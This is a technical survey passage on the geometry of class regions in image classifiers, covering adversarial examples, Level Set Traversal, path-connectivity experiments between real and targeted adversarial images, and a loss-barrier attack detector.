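One of the benchmarks shows that a failed search does little to settle whether an adversarial example exists. It uses two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with two and three layers, and an L∞ budget of only 1/255. Its designers discarded every image on which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, as well as the images that a simple verifier could easily prove safe. Each remaining image still counts as unresolved after 100,000 gradient steps without a successful attack. The designers say only that the filter has "mostly" removed images with adversarial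 examples.

Those networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and includes properties that allow all 150,528 input values to change.

Certificates usually exclude all wrong classes at once. To exclude only "goose", it is enough to prove that "dog" outscores "goose" throughout the ball, which can be true even if the ball contains inputs that the network labels "wolf".

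Even a successful adversarial example can be doubtful if it lies very close to a class boundary, because two programs may round numbers differently. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must meet the input constraints exactly. If its outputs meet their constraints only to within 0.0001, it still earns points, but Ladner and colleagues don't let it overturn another tool's proof. Minimum-norm attacks are the most exposed to this problem because they stop near the boundary. A fixed-budget attack that ends at high confidence is much less exposed.

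Several successful attacks from one starting image add little information about the wider region. By the triangle inequality, any two points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. For an L∞ budget of 8/255, they differ by at most 16/255 in any single pixel value, or about 24 in L2 distance at full ImageNet size. Even if these points are all connected, the connection covers only a small neighbourhood of the dog photograph. The attack evaluates no part of the "goose" region farther than ε from that photograph.

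Using more starting images covers more of the space, but the share remains tiny. One such ball fills at most (16/255)^150,528 of the cube of valid images, or about 10^−181,000, and a million balls raise the exponent by only six. Most of the cube looks like static, though, so distances between actual photographs are a fairer measure than volume.

### The ball compared with the distance between classes

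In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class. They searched four datasets exhaustively: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs in nine classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels). Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Common budget | Smallest distance to another class | Smallest distance in budgets | Average distance to the nearest image of another class |
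|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 | 0.479 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 | 0.264 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 | 0.492 |

They left out a few faulty images, such as a photograph that appears twice in Restricted ImageNet, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but even with a budget of 8/255 (0.031), the smallest distance would be 5.7 times the budget. Full-size photographs are probably at least as far apart, since averaging neighbouring pixels cannot increase the largest difference between two images.

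In all four collections, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the budget, so the balls around two such images never overlap. An attack that starts from a dog image therefore can't return any image that an attack starting from a goose image could return.

These distances also show how much of the straight line lies outside the ball. Let D be the L∞ distance between the two original images. The pixel value that differs most between them leaves its permitted range within the first 2ε/(D + ε) of the line, measured from the attacked image. At least 74 percent of the line is therefore outside the ball for the closest pair in CIFAR-10, and at least 87 percent for a pair at the average distance in the table.

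The averages are weak evidence about classes. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement after giving the images random labels. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. Most photographs are far from all others, including those of their own class, and for most, a ball of the usual size contains no other photograph. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how an image can therefore be well separated from other classes but still closer to one of their members than to any other member of its own class.

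Later measurements agree that classes are separated. *OCCAM* (2024) reports non-zero L1, L2 and L∞ distances between most images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The exceptions are duplicate images with conflicting labels, and there were only 4 of these among 40,000 training images.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) provides indirect evidence for the L2 norm. Dai and colleagues computed the lowest error that any classifier could have on a set of training images under attack. Some error is unavoidable whenever the balls around two images of different classes overlap, because the attacker can move both images to the same point. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error is 0 at an L2 budget of 2.0, so images of different classes must be more than 4 apart. That budget is slightly more than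 1.74, the L2 distance from the center of the usual L∞ ball on CIFAR-10 to its corners. But at a budget of just 3, they counted 3 million sets of three CIFAR-10 images, all from different classes, whose balls share a common point.

Class regions fill the whole space and border on one another, even when the photographs in different classes are far apart. Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has no adversarial examples less than r from any of them. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest image in the data. An input less than r from a dog photograph is more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier labels it "dog". For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

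The normally trained CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues tested classified 93.8 percent of test images correctly, but none under an attack that aimed at every wrong class in turn with a budget of 0.031. Every ball of that radius around a correctly classified test image therefore contained part of another class region, although the nearest training image of another class was at least 0.220 away. A network of the same design, trained with access to the test images, classified 99.99 percent of them correctly under attack. So a successful attack shows that the regions a particular network has learned come close to photographs that are far from each other.

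### What surrounds an attacked image

One can learn more by starting at the attacked image and moving outward past the edge of the ball. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) did this for untargeted attacks, so its results apply to targeted ones only by analogy.

On CIFAR-10, they chose 1,000 random orthogonal directions. Along each, they moved in steps of 2/255 (root-mean-square change per value) until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. On MNIST, they followed 784 directions both ways, or 1,568 in all.

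The results depended strongly on the attack. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with κ = 0 left images right beside the boundary, where a short step in most directions led back to the original class. Cao and Gong's defence exploits this by classifying 100 random points in a small cube around the input and taking the majority label. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the vote recovered the right label for 71 percent of these attacked images, all of which the network alone had misclassified.

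He and colleagues built an attack that has to succeed on 20 slightly shifted copies of the image at once. The average perturbation grew only from 0.82 to 1.13 brightness steps out of 255, but the vote now recovered just 5 percent. So the wrong region near a photograph is often more than a thin sliver, and a point slightly deeper inside it can move a little in most random directions without leaving it.

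The adversarial image's surroundings still differed from those of a real photograph. Decision boundaries tended to be closer, and a small network given only the boundary distances and neighbouring classes could tell the two kinds of image apart with 90.4 percent accuracy. Such a detector works less well on attacks it wasn't trained on. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, a detector trained on Carlini and Wagner's examples missed 56.8 percent of the new attack's examples.

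An experiment on ImageNet comes closest to the fixed-budget attack. The fast gradient sign method with a budget of 8/255 changed images by an average of 0.031 per value, against 0.0005 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its images withstood random changes much better than that attack's, and the mix of classes around them looked more like that around real photographs. The detector wrongly flagged 39 percent of real images and missed 41 percent of attacked ones, not far from guessing. The experiment used only 450 images, and He and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest that an attack that uses its whole budget can end up in a roomier part of the wrong region than one that stops at the border.

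Each outward walk adds a straight segment to the known part of the region, provided the label doesn't change unnoticed between checks. Together the segments form a star-like set around the attacked image, larger than anything the attack returns. But random directions are a poor way to find real members of the class. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from the direction toward any given photograph. A thousand random directions can easily miss a narrow extension of the region that leads to that photograph. Each walk also ends at the first boundary, even if the same class resumes beyond it.

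## Tracing high-confidence regions without a fixed perturbation budget

Level Set Traversal (LST), an algorithm by Balasubramanian and colleagues, can start at a real photograph of a goose and move toward a photograph of a dog, taking only steps that keep the network confident in "goose". This differs from walking in random directions away from an attacked image. LST grew out of research on large, obvious changes to an image that leave the network's output unchanged, the opposite of the usual adversarial example.

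### Large changes that leave the output unchanged

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an *invariance-based adversarial example* as an altered image that a person would put in a different class even though the network's output stays the same. This output can be the label, the logits or the activations of some layer.

To produce such images exactly, they built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It has as many output values as input values, but only the first 1,000, the logits, determine the label. They combined the logits from one photograph with the other output values from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the first one's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate was 29.5 percent, close to the 28.7 percent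 of the standard network VGG19, so the failure was not due to an unusually poor classifier. For ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, a gradient search for matching logits gave similar images, though their logits matched only approximately.

Invertibility also means that each class region of such a network is connected, at least if paths may pass through arrays with values outside the range from 0 to 1. In the space of outputs, the points labelled "goose" form a convex set, because the label only requires the goose logit to be the largest. The inverse network is continuous, so it maps each straight line in that set to an unbroken path of images labelled "goose". The argument does not extend to an ordinary network such as ResNet-152.

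In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) returned to a fixed perturbation budget. They looked for changes of at most ε that make people read a handwritten digit differently. They tested a network certified to classify 87 percent of the MNIST test digits correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. The network still gave the original label for 96 of 100 automatically altered digits, but it agreed with human readers on only 60 percent, according to the paper's introduction, or 63 percent, according to its detailed results. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with human readers 12 percent of the time.

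The certificate was correct, but its ball of radius 0.4 was too large, because it included images that people recognise as other digits. Yang and colleagues' figure of 0.737 for the smallest distance between MNIST images of different classes doesn't rule this out, since the dataset doesn't contain those images. Because a norm ball is convex, the certificate also proves that the straight line from a certified digit to any altered version in the ball stays in the class region. A "3" altered within the ball until people see a "5" is therefore in the same connected piece of the "3" region as the original.

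MNIST is unusual in allowing guarantees over such large balls. To change a photograph of a goose into one of a dog, a search has to go outside the usual ball and proceed without a guarantee.

### The steps of Level Set Traversal

LST takes a source image x_s, here the goose, and a destination image x_t, here the dog. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the dog the target image, but its class is not a target class in the usual sense, since the aim is to keep the network from ever outputting it. Starting from x = x_s, the algorithm repeats these steps:

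1. Subtract the current image from the destination: Δ = x_t − x.
2. Compute g, the gradient with respect to x of the cross-entropy toward the source class, "goose".
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g: Δ_⊥ = Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g.
4. Scale the result by η = 0.01, which gives a step of at most one percent of the remaining difference.
5. Compute a correction r that points against g and so raises the confidence in "goose". Clip each of its values to between −ε and ε, with ε = 0.002.
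6. Form the new image x + ηΔ_⊥ + r. If the confidence in "goose" is more than δ = 0.2 below that of the source image, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise continue, for up to 400 iterations.

These are the ImageNet settings. The published listing adds each new correction, −εg, to the previous one before clipping, and the accompanying text describes a moving average that smooths the corrections.

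The ε in this algorithm limits the correction in each iteration but not the total displacement, so it is not a perturbation budget. An ε of 0.002 allows a correction of about half a brightness step out of 255. Over 400 iterations, corrections of the same sign could change a value by 0.8, about 25 times the common budget of 8/255. The main step is not clipped. If the projection removed nothing and the corrections were negligible, 400 steps would cover 1 − 0.99^400, or 98 percent, of the way to the destination. For a dog image and a goose image that are 116 apart in L2 distance, that is more than nine times the largest L2 displacement that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits.

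### Why a step orthogonal to the gradient preserves confidence

Write p(x) for the confidence in the source class. For a small step v,

p(x + v) = p(x) + ∇p(x)·v + terms of order ‖v‖².

The loss is −ln p, so its gradient is g = −∇p/p, which lies on the same line as ∇p. A step with g·v = 0 therefore also has ∇p·v = 0, and the first-order change in confidence vanishes. The step in LST meets this condition by construction:

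g·Δ_⊥ = g·Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²)(g·g) = 0.

Δ_⊥ is the direction orthogonal to g that points most nearly toward the destination. Fixing the destination therefore determines a single path, even though 150,527 independent directions preserve confidence to first order.

The remaining error depends on how sharply the surface of constant confidence curves. The error in each step grows with the square of the step length, so halving the step length quarters the error per step and halves the total, since the path then takes twice as many steps. The correction in step 5 compensates for this error. Its size adjusts automatically to some extent, because the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero when the network assigns "goose" a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls.

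Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a linear layer that turns n numbers into m. If n is larger than m, the input can move any distance in at least n − m independent directions without changing the layer's output. On CIFAR-10, such moves changed the final outputs of trained networks by less than 10^−14, which is rounding error.

Whether a network's first layer discards some input directions depends on its design. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns the 768 values of each patch into 384, so at least 75,264 independent directions in its 150,528-dimensional input space have no effect on the output. The first layer of ResNet-50 turns 150,528 values into 802,816, and Chen and colleagues' result implies that it discards no direction. Even in DeiT-S, moving along the discarded directions can't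 lead from a goose to a correctly labelled dog, because the output would have to change. LST has far more freedom because it only has to keep one number, the confidence in the source class, roughly constant.

### One iteration in two dimensions

Take a classifier with two classes and two input values of any size. Let the source class's logit exceed the other by

lead = 27 − x₁² − x₂².

The source class's region is then a disc of radius about 5.2 around the origin. The current point is (3, 4), where the lead is 2 and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881. The destination is (10, 5), far outside the disc. To make the effects visible, let η = 0.1 and ε = 0.02.

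The difference Δ is (7, 1). The gradient of the loss is 2(1 − p)(x₁, x₂), or (0.72, 0.95), which points straight outward along (0.6, 0.8). The component of Δ in that direction has length 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Removing it leaves (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), and scaling by η gives a step of (0.4, −0.3). The correction is −0.02 × (0.72, 0.95) = (−0.014, −0.019). Both components are within ±0.02, so the clip has no effect.

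| Point | Coordinates | Lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4) | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| After a step of 0.1Δ straight toward the destination | (3.7, 4.1) | −3.50 | 0.029 |
| After the orthogonal step | (3.4, 3.7) | 1.75 | 0.852 |
| After the orthogonal step and the correction | (3.386, 3.681) | 1.99 | 0.880 |

The direct step leaves the class region. The orthogonal step lowers confidence by 0.03 because the circle curves away from it, and the correction restores nearly all of that loss.

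Further iterations move the point around the disc but can't bring it close to the destination, because the nearest point of the region is almost 6 away. Projection keeps the search inside a region but doesn't guarantee that the region extends to the destination. When LST does get close to a photograph of a dog, it shows that the network's "goose" region extends close to that photograph.

In the example, the projection removed a component of length 5 from Δ, which had length 7.1. In 150,528 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 0.3 percent of the vector's length. Real gradients are not random, but the comparison suggests why a search that fails in two dimensions can succeed with photographs.

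### Confidence on the straight lines

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran LST on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five randomly chosen destinations from other classes. They tested normally and adversarially trained versions of both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. The adversarial training used perturbations within an L∞ budget of 4/255.

In one example, a goose gradually becomes a Scottish terrier while the normal ResNet-50 keeps labelling it "goose" with very high confidence. The final images generally look almost the same as their destination images, though some from the adversarially trained networks show traces of the source. Confidence stays high along the path LST takes because the stopping rule checks it at every iteration. The algorithm doesn't require high confidence along the straight line from the source to the final image, so Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence there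 separately.

| Network | Confidence on source image | Average on straight lines | Average over triangles | Share of triangle above source confidence minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

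The last network's confidence of 0.73 on the lines is only slightly below the 0.76 it gives the unaltered source images. In two of the other three cases, confidence is higher on the lines than on the source images, which is possible because the corrections keep raising it.

An average confidence can hide short dips along a line. For the normal ResNet-50, an average of 0.96 means that at most 8 percent of the points on the lines have a confidence of 0.5 or less. If those points were spread over many lines, many lines could have a short dip. The median confidence is almost 1.0 at every position, so dips are not typical at any one position. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the connection as holding for all pairs, but these averages do not establish that.

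The structure of networks such as ResNet-50 may be part of the explanation. Their logits are linear within each of many small cells of the input space, and each cell has its own gradient for a given logit. To keep the logit constant, a line that crosses n cells has to be orthogonal to up to n gradients, and if n is smaller than d, there are typically d − n independent directions that qualify. Balasubramanian and colleagues offer this as a reason long straight lines of high confidence can exist. It doesn't explain why such lines end so close to arbitrary photographs.

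### The star and the space between its arms

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a star-like structure, since the lines run from one source image toward every destination tried. The goose photograph is the centre, and each arm ends near a photograph of something else. The researchers suggest that there may be as many arms as there are images in all other classes. If an arm is extended even slightly past its final image, confidence in "goose" drops quickly.

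The main finding is that the arms exist for randomly chosen destinations and extend almost all the way to them. The star-like shape alone is not a discovery, because any collection of lines from one point has it. If two inputs that resemble a dog and a meerkat both lie at the ends of unbroken arms, a path within the high-confidence region joins them, with a single bend at the goose.

The triangles measure how much of the space between two arms also belongs to the source class. Each has the source image and two LST outputs as its corners. Five outputs give ten triangles per source, and Balasubramanian and colleagues evaluated 66 evenly spaced points in each. Such a grid has 11 points on each side, so 21 of the 66 lie on the two arms. If those 21 have the arms' average confidence of 0.96, the other 45 average only about 0.37 for the normal ResNet-50. The same calculation gives about 0.78 for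 the adversarially trained version.

In the normal ResNet-50, points tend to be either well inside the region or well outside it. About half of each triangle (0.51) is within 0.1 of the source's confidence, and relaxing the limit to 0.3 raises that share only to 0.54. The confident part lies mostly near the centre. In a separate test on 500 images, the average over the triangles was 0.91 after 100 iterations, when the outputs had come just over 60 percent of the way, and 0.56 after 400. The region appears to be broad around the goose and to split into narrower arms further out.

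Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes, well beyond the budget used in training. The two versions of ResNet-50 support this conclusion. It is also consistent with the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that digit classifiers trained against larger perturbations agreed less often with people on invariance-based examples. The DeiT-S results suggest the opposite on most measures. The adversarially trained version has lower confidence over the triangles, and its outputs keep more visible traces of the source. Because the two pairs of networks disagree, they support the general claim only weakly.

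On CIFAR-10, with one normal and three adversarially trained networks, high confidence covers more of each triangle. The normal network's confidence averages 0.86 over the triangles. In the other three, more than 99 percent of each triangle is within 0.1 of the source's confidence or above it, although that confidence is only 0.63 to 0.75. Part of the contrast may arise because LST stopped much further from the destinations on the adversarially trained networks, and confidence is higher across triangles that extend less far from the source.

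### How far the result depends on the algorithm

The measured confidence depends on LST's settings, because different settings return different images. In tests on 500 photographs with the normal ResNet-50, 400 iterations with η = 0.01 gave an average confidence of 0.960 on the straight lines. With η = 0.04, 100 iterations ended just as close to the destinations, but the average was 0.993. A correction ten times smaller than the default lowered the average to 0.92, and one ten times larger raised it to 0.98. Without any correction, LST tended to stop early, more than ten times as far from the destination.

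The sensitivity to settings matters less for showing that a confident connection exists than for comparing networks. One high-confidence line is enough to show that such a connection exists, so the setting that gives 0.993 is more informative. A low value may reflect a poor choice of path, because LST follows only one path per pair of images, and if that path ends early, another might go further. The algorithm also relies on useful gradients, so if a network's gradients are uninformative, its region could appear small when it isn't.

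About 5,000 lines per network, with random destinations, provide good evidence about typical pairs of ImageNet photographs, but little about directions that don't lead toward a photograph. The triangles also cover little of the input space, because each is a two-dimensional slice of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that extending the measurement to higher-dimensional shapes quickly becomes impractical.

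Vrabel and colleagues describe the images LST finds as pathological samples outside the training distribution, and they instead study connections between a wider range of inputs. This is a reason not to treat the arms as a guide to how a network handles ordinary photographs, but it doesn't affect the question of connectedness, which covers unusual inputs too.

### Related methods and newer networks

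Later studies have examined the same insensitivity with other algorithms. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) gives a method for transformers that is closely related to LST. At each point, it computes the directions in which the network's whole output stays constant to first order, then follows one of them to explore without a set destination. It differs from LST, which holds only a single probability constant and moves toward a destination.

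*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to move an image as far as possible from a reference while keeping the activation of one ResNet-50 unit nearly the same. The search can measure distance in pixels or in the activations of a deeper layer, so it can look for large changes in content as well as in brightness. It produces final images but no path from them back to the reference.

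*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the perturbation budget by requiring the change to be *at least* a given size while the label stays the same. Whenever a step brings the image inside the norm ball, the algorithm moves it back to the surface. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still gave the correct label with a confidence of about 1.0 at an L2 distance of 16, where the images looked like coloured noise. A second, independently trained network classified 48.5 percent of them correctly, and a pilot with five people also found a gap between human and machine. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success.

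Borji's images increasingly resemble noise, and he did not test the lines that lead to them, but his results suggest that the remote parts of a class region are specific to one network. When he altered ImageNet photographs while keeping their ResNet-152 label, VGG-16 gave the same label to 10 percent of them, and to none at the largest distance. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) offers similar evidence from images that produce the same activations in a late layer as a reference photograph. People could not recognise the images made for a single network, but those made for several networks at once, including a vision transformer, were easier to recognise.

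Swaminathan and Akgün provide the closest evidence on the space between images for newer classifiers. They took sets of four images that a network gave the same label, joined them in a loop of paths within the class region, and tried to span the loop with a surface that also stays inside. Unlike the LST triangles, their test checks only the label and ignores confidence. The simplest surface, a direct blend of the four images, passed in 16 percent of cases for ResNet-50, 28 percent for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 42 percent for Swin-T, a later transformer. When it failed, they divided it into smaller patches and moved the points that fell outside the region back in. At the resolution they tested, they found a surface that stayed inside for all 6,000 loops across six networks. A flat triangle with a large low-confidence area, like those of the normal ResNet-50, is therefore poor evidence of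 a hole in the class region, since a bent surface with the same edges may stay inside the region.

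## The case that targeted examples belong to one connected class region

A targeted adversarial example is weak evidence about the shape of its class region by itself, but pairing it with a real photograph of the target class gives a demanding test of whether the region is connected. For example, a dog photograph altered to be classified as "goose" has almost nothing in common with a real goose photograph except the label. If the "goose" region had several pieces, these two images would be good candidates for lying in different ones.

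Fawzi and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 pairs and found a path for every pair. They conclude that a deep network creates one large connected region per class, contrary to what they call the common belief that class regions are disconnected and concentrate around data points.

### Repairing a path at its midpoint

The algorithm behind this result comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. It takes two inputs with the same label, x₁ and x₂, and builds a path out of straight segments:

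1. Find the midpoint of x₁ and x₂.
2. If the network gives the midpoint another label, add the smallest perturbation, in L2 distance, that restores the shared label.
3. Sample points along the segment from x₁ to the midpoint and along the segment from the midpoint to x₂.
4. If every sampled point has the shared label, return the path. Otherwise, apply the whole procedure to each half separately and join the results.

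If the midpoint has the right label, step 3 checks the straight line, so the algorithm bends a path only where it has to. The points where segments meet are the path's *anchor points*.

Suppose the class region is the whole plane except for a disc of radius 1 around (0, −0.6), and the two inputs are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The straight line between them crosses the disc, and its midpoint (0, 0) has the wrong label. The edge of the region nearest the midpoint is at (0, 0.4). Numerical searches usually stop slightly past an edge, say at (0, 0.45). The two segments through that point miss the disc by about 0.02, so the algorithm returns them as a path 2.5 percent longer than the straight line. If the search had stopped exactly at the edge, both segments would have crossed the disc, and each would have needed another repair.

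Step 2 is a minimum-norm targeted attack that starts from the midpoint and aims for the label the two endpoints share. The midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure, which the network may well label as something else. The algorithm can work because a small perturbation is often enough to change that label to the shared one. The sensitivity that lets an attacker get a photo of a dog labeled "goose" therefore also helps the algorithm keep a path inside the "goose" region.

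These repairs have no perturbation budget, so each midpoint can move as far as it needs to.

### One thousand pairs of each kind

The main experiment used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and three kinds of pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each:

- two photographs that the network gives the same label
- a photograph and a targeted adversarial example made from an image with a different label
- a photograph and a targeted adversarial example made from random noise, scaled to the typical norm of an image.

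Fawzi and colleagues matched the images by the label the network gave them, whether or not it was correct. They cite Szegedy and colleagues' minimum-norm attack for the perturbation, so the adversarial examples probably lay near the edge of the target region.

The algorithm found paths for all three kinds of pairs. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks (Supplementary material)* illustrates one pair, a photograph and a targeted example. The straight line between them leaves the class region, but a bent path stays inside it. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 gave similar results, although the detailed figures are for CaffeNet only.

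The paths had about 10 anchor points on average and were almost straight. Fawzi and colleagues divided each path's total length by the straight-line distance between its ends. The average ratio was 1 + 10⁻⁴, so the paths were on average 0.01% longer than a straight line.

This ratio limits how far a path can stray from the straight line. If the ends are a distance L apart and the path passes through a point at a distance h from the line, the path's length is at least

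2√((L/2)² + h²).

Setting this equal to 1.0001L gives h of about 0.007L. For a dog and a goose that are 116 apart in L2 distance, such a path stays within about 0.8 of the straight line. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 12.2, 15 times as much. Individual paths may stray further than the average implies, but the repairs were typically small even by the standards of adversarial attacks.

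The class region is not convex, even though paths within it need only small detours from a straight line. Fawzi and colleagues also mixed randomly chosen photographs with the same label in random proportions. A mixture of two photographs kept the label about 80 percent of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually lost it. Each mixture of two tests only one point on the line between the photographs, so the share of straight lines that stay inside the region from end to end is at most about 80 percent and probably lower.

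### What the sampling can miss

The algorithm checks a path only at sampled points. Fawzi and colleagues set the spacing between these points to about one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original images. For two images 116 apart, the spacing is about 0.012, which means roughly 10,000 checks. The path could still pass through another class between two neighbouring points without being detected.

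Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they have no formal certificate that the whole path stays in the region, since the region's boundary could meander between samples. They still consider the sampling conservative. In their view, training methods such as weight decay keep the boundary from curving too sharply. Weight decay penalises large weights but sets no fixed limit on them, so it makes narrow gaps less likely without ruling them out.

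Fawzi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a continuous path always exists between points sampled from the same region. In the 2018 version, they wrote that the evidence "hints" at this. The weaker wording better suits an experiment with 3,000 pairs and finite sampling.

Swaminathan and Akgün used the same algorithm to build all four sides of each of their 6,000 loops, for a total of 24,000 paths. They completed 61 of the loops after the first run, either by substituting other images of the same class or by repeating a run whose output was missing. The paths' endpoints were all real photographs, so the experiment supports the claim about ordinary images on newer networks but doesn't test the claim about targeted examples.

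Fawzi and colleagues also give only one average for all three kinds of pairs, which doesn't show whether an adversarial example is harder to connect than a photograph.

### Barriers between real and adversarial images

Vrabel and colleagues compared the two cases directly, using an idea from research on how networks train. Two training runs usually produce different weights, but researchers often find a path between the two sets of weights along which the loss stays low. This property is called *mode connectivity*. Vrabel and colleagues fixed the weights and varied the image instead. In their version, a *mode* is an input with a very low cross-entropy for some class, and a *loss barrier* is a rise in that cross-entropy along a path from one mode to another.

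They treat two inputs as connected if the loss stays below about 0.001 along the whole path between them. A cross-entropy of 0.001 corresponds to a confidence of 0.999, so the path has to stay inside the superlevel set at 0.999. This is much stricter than requiring only that the label stay the same.

Their method for getting past a barrier resembles the midpoint algorithm but alters a different point. They evaluate the loss at 1,000 points on the straight line between modes A and C and pick the point with the highest loss, B. An optimiser then alters B to lower the loss, while two small penalties discourage large changes and differences between neighbouring pixels. The altered point, B′, must stay in the hyperplane through B perpendicular to the line. Otherwise, the optimiser could slide B along the line toward A or C, where the loss is already low, and leave the barrier in place.

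For two photographs of jackfruit and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, one repair was enough. It replaced B, the point where the network's confidence in the jackfruit class was lowest, with B′, and the loss stayed below 0.001 from A to B′ and from B′ to C. The largest change to any pixel value was between 1 and 5 percent of the highest value in the image, and B and B′ look almost identical.

To make a targeted adversarial example, Vrabel and colleagues took a photograph of a revolver and minimised

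CE(f(x + δ), "golf ball") + 0.1 × (mean squared change) + 10⁻⁷ × (differences between neighbouring pixels).

This attack penalises the size of the change instead of capping it with a budget ε. The penalty is light, since a root-mean-square change of 0.1 per value adds only 0.001 to the total. It therefore does little to stop the optimiser at the edge of the "golf ball" region, and the optimiser can keep increasing the confidence.

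Vrabel and colleagues then tried to connect the altered revolver to a real golf ball. After one repair, both new segments still had barriers far above 0.001. They report that repeating the repair on each segment removes these barriers too, although their plot for this pair stops after the first round. The final path has more bends than the one between the two jackfruits.

Strange-looking images can be easy to connect. In another test, Vrabel and colleagues produced two "golf ball" images from random noise. One partly resembled a golf ball, and the other was a fine-grained pattern with no recognisable object. A single repair joined them, and Vrabel and colleagues say no further barriers appeared because both images had almost zero loss. The altered revolver also differs from the golf ball images because it still contains a clear picture of something from another class, which may add to the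 difficulty. Vrabel and colleagues even found paths in an untrained network, which they explain with percolation theory, the study of when randomly labelled cells join up.

### Five thousand straight lines

The revolver is a single example, so to measure barriers more systematically, Vrabel and colleagues formed seven pairs of photographs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They dropped the two pairs per class whose images differed most in loss, which left 5,000. They built another 5,000 pairs, each combining a photograph of one class with a targeted adversarial example made from a photograph of another class. For every pair, they calculated the loss along the straight line between its two images.

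| Pair | Mean peak loss | Median peak loss | Confidence at the median peak | Median rise above the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and real | 2.27 | 1.79 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Real and adversarial | 5.82 | 5.99 | 0.0025 | 5.30 |

An input with a confidence of 0.0025 has almost certainly left the class region. The typical line between a real image and an adversarial one therefore crosses other classes, which agrees with the valley that Balasubramanian and colleagues found on ResNet-50. An input with a confidence of 0.17 can be inside or outside the class region, so some lines between real photographs may stay inside it even when confidence falls this low.

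The last column is the fairer comparison, because the peak loss also depends on how confident the network was at the two ends. For pairs of real photographs, the mean peak was 2.27 and the mean rise above the worse end was 1.00, so the worse photograph had an average loss of 1.27. The network had probably mislabelled some of these photographs. For the other pairs, the loss at the worse end averaged 0.63. Measured from the worse end, the median barrier is 11 times as high between a real and an adversarial image as between two real ones.

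This experiment measured only straight lines. The claim that the barriers can be bypassed rests on a smaller set of examples, for which Vrabel and colleagues report always finding a path. The two studies complement each other, since Fawzi and colleagues connected 1,000 targeted examples to real images but checked only the label, while Vrabel and colleagues required near-certainty along the whole path but found such paths for far fewer pairs.

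Their results on the shape of the paths are also compatible. A path with many bends can be only 0.01% longer than the straight line if each bend is slight. It can also avoid high loss on the straight line if a point with low loss lies a short distance to the side.

### Using the barrier to detect attacks

If the line from an adversarial image to a real one usually has a high loss barrier, a barrier can be a sign that an image is adversarial. Vrabel and colleagues built a detector on this idea. For each image, the detector takes the network's label, draws a straight line to a stored reference photograph of that class, and records the loss along the line. A second classifier then uses this curve and the image's logits to judge whether the image is adversarial.

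The detector was tested on a VGG-16 network with an existing benchmark of five attacks and compared with five other detectors. The figures are percentages of correct decisions.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: barrier detector | CIFAR-10: best other | CIFAR-100: barrier detector | CIFAR-100: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| Its iterated version | 95.2 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 97.1 |
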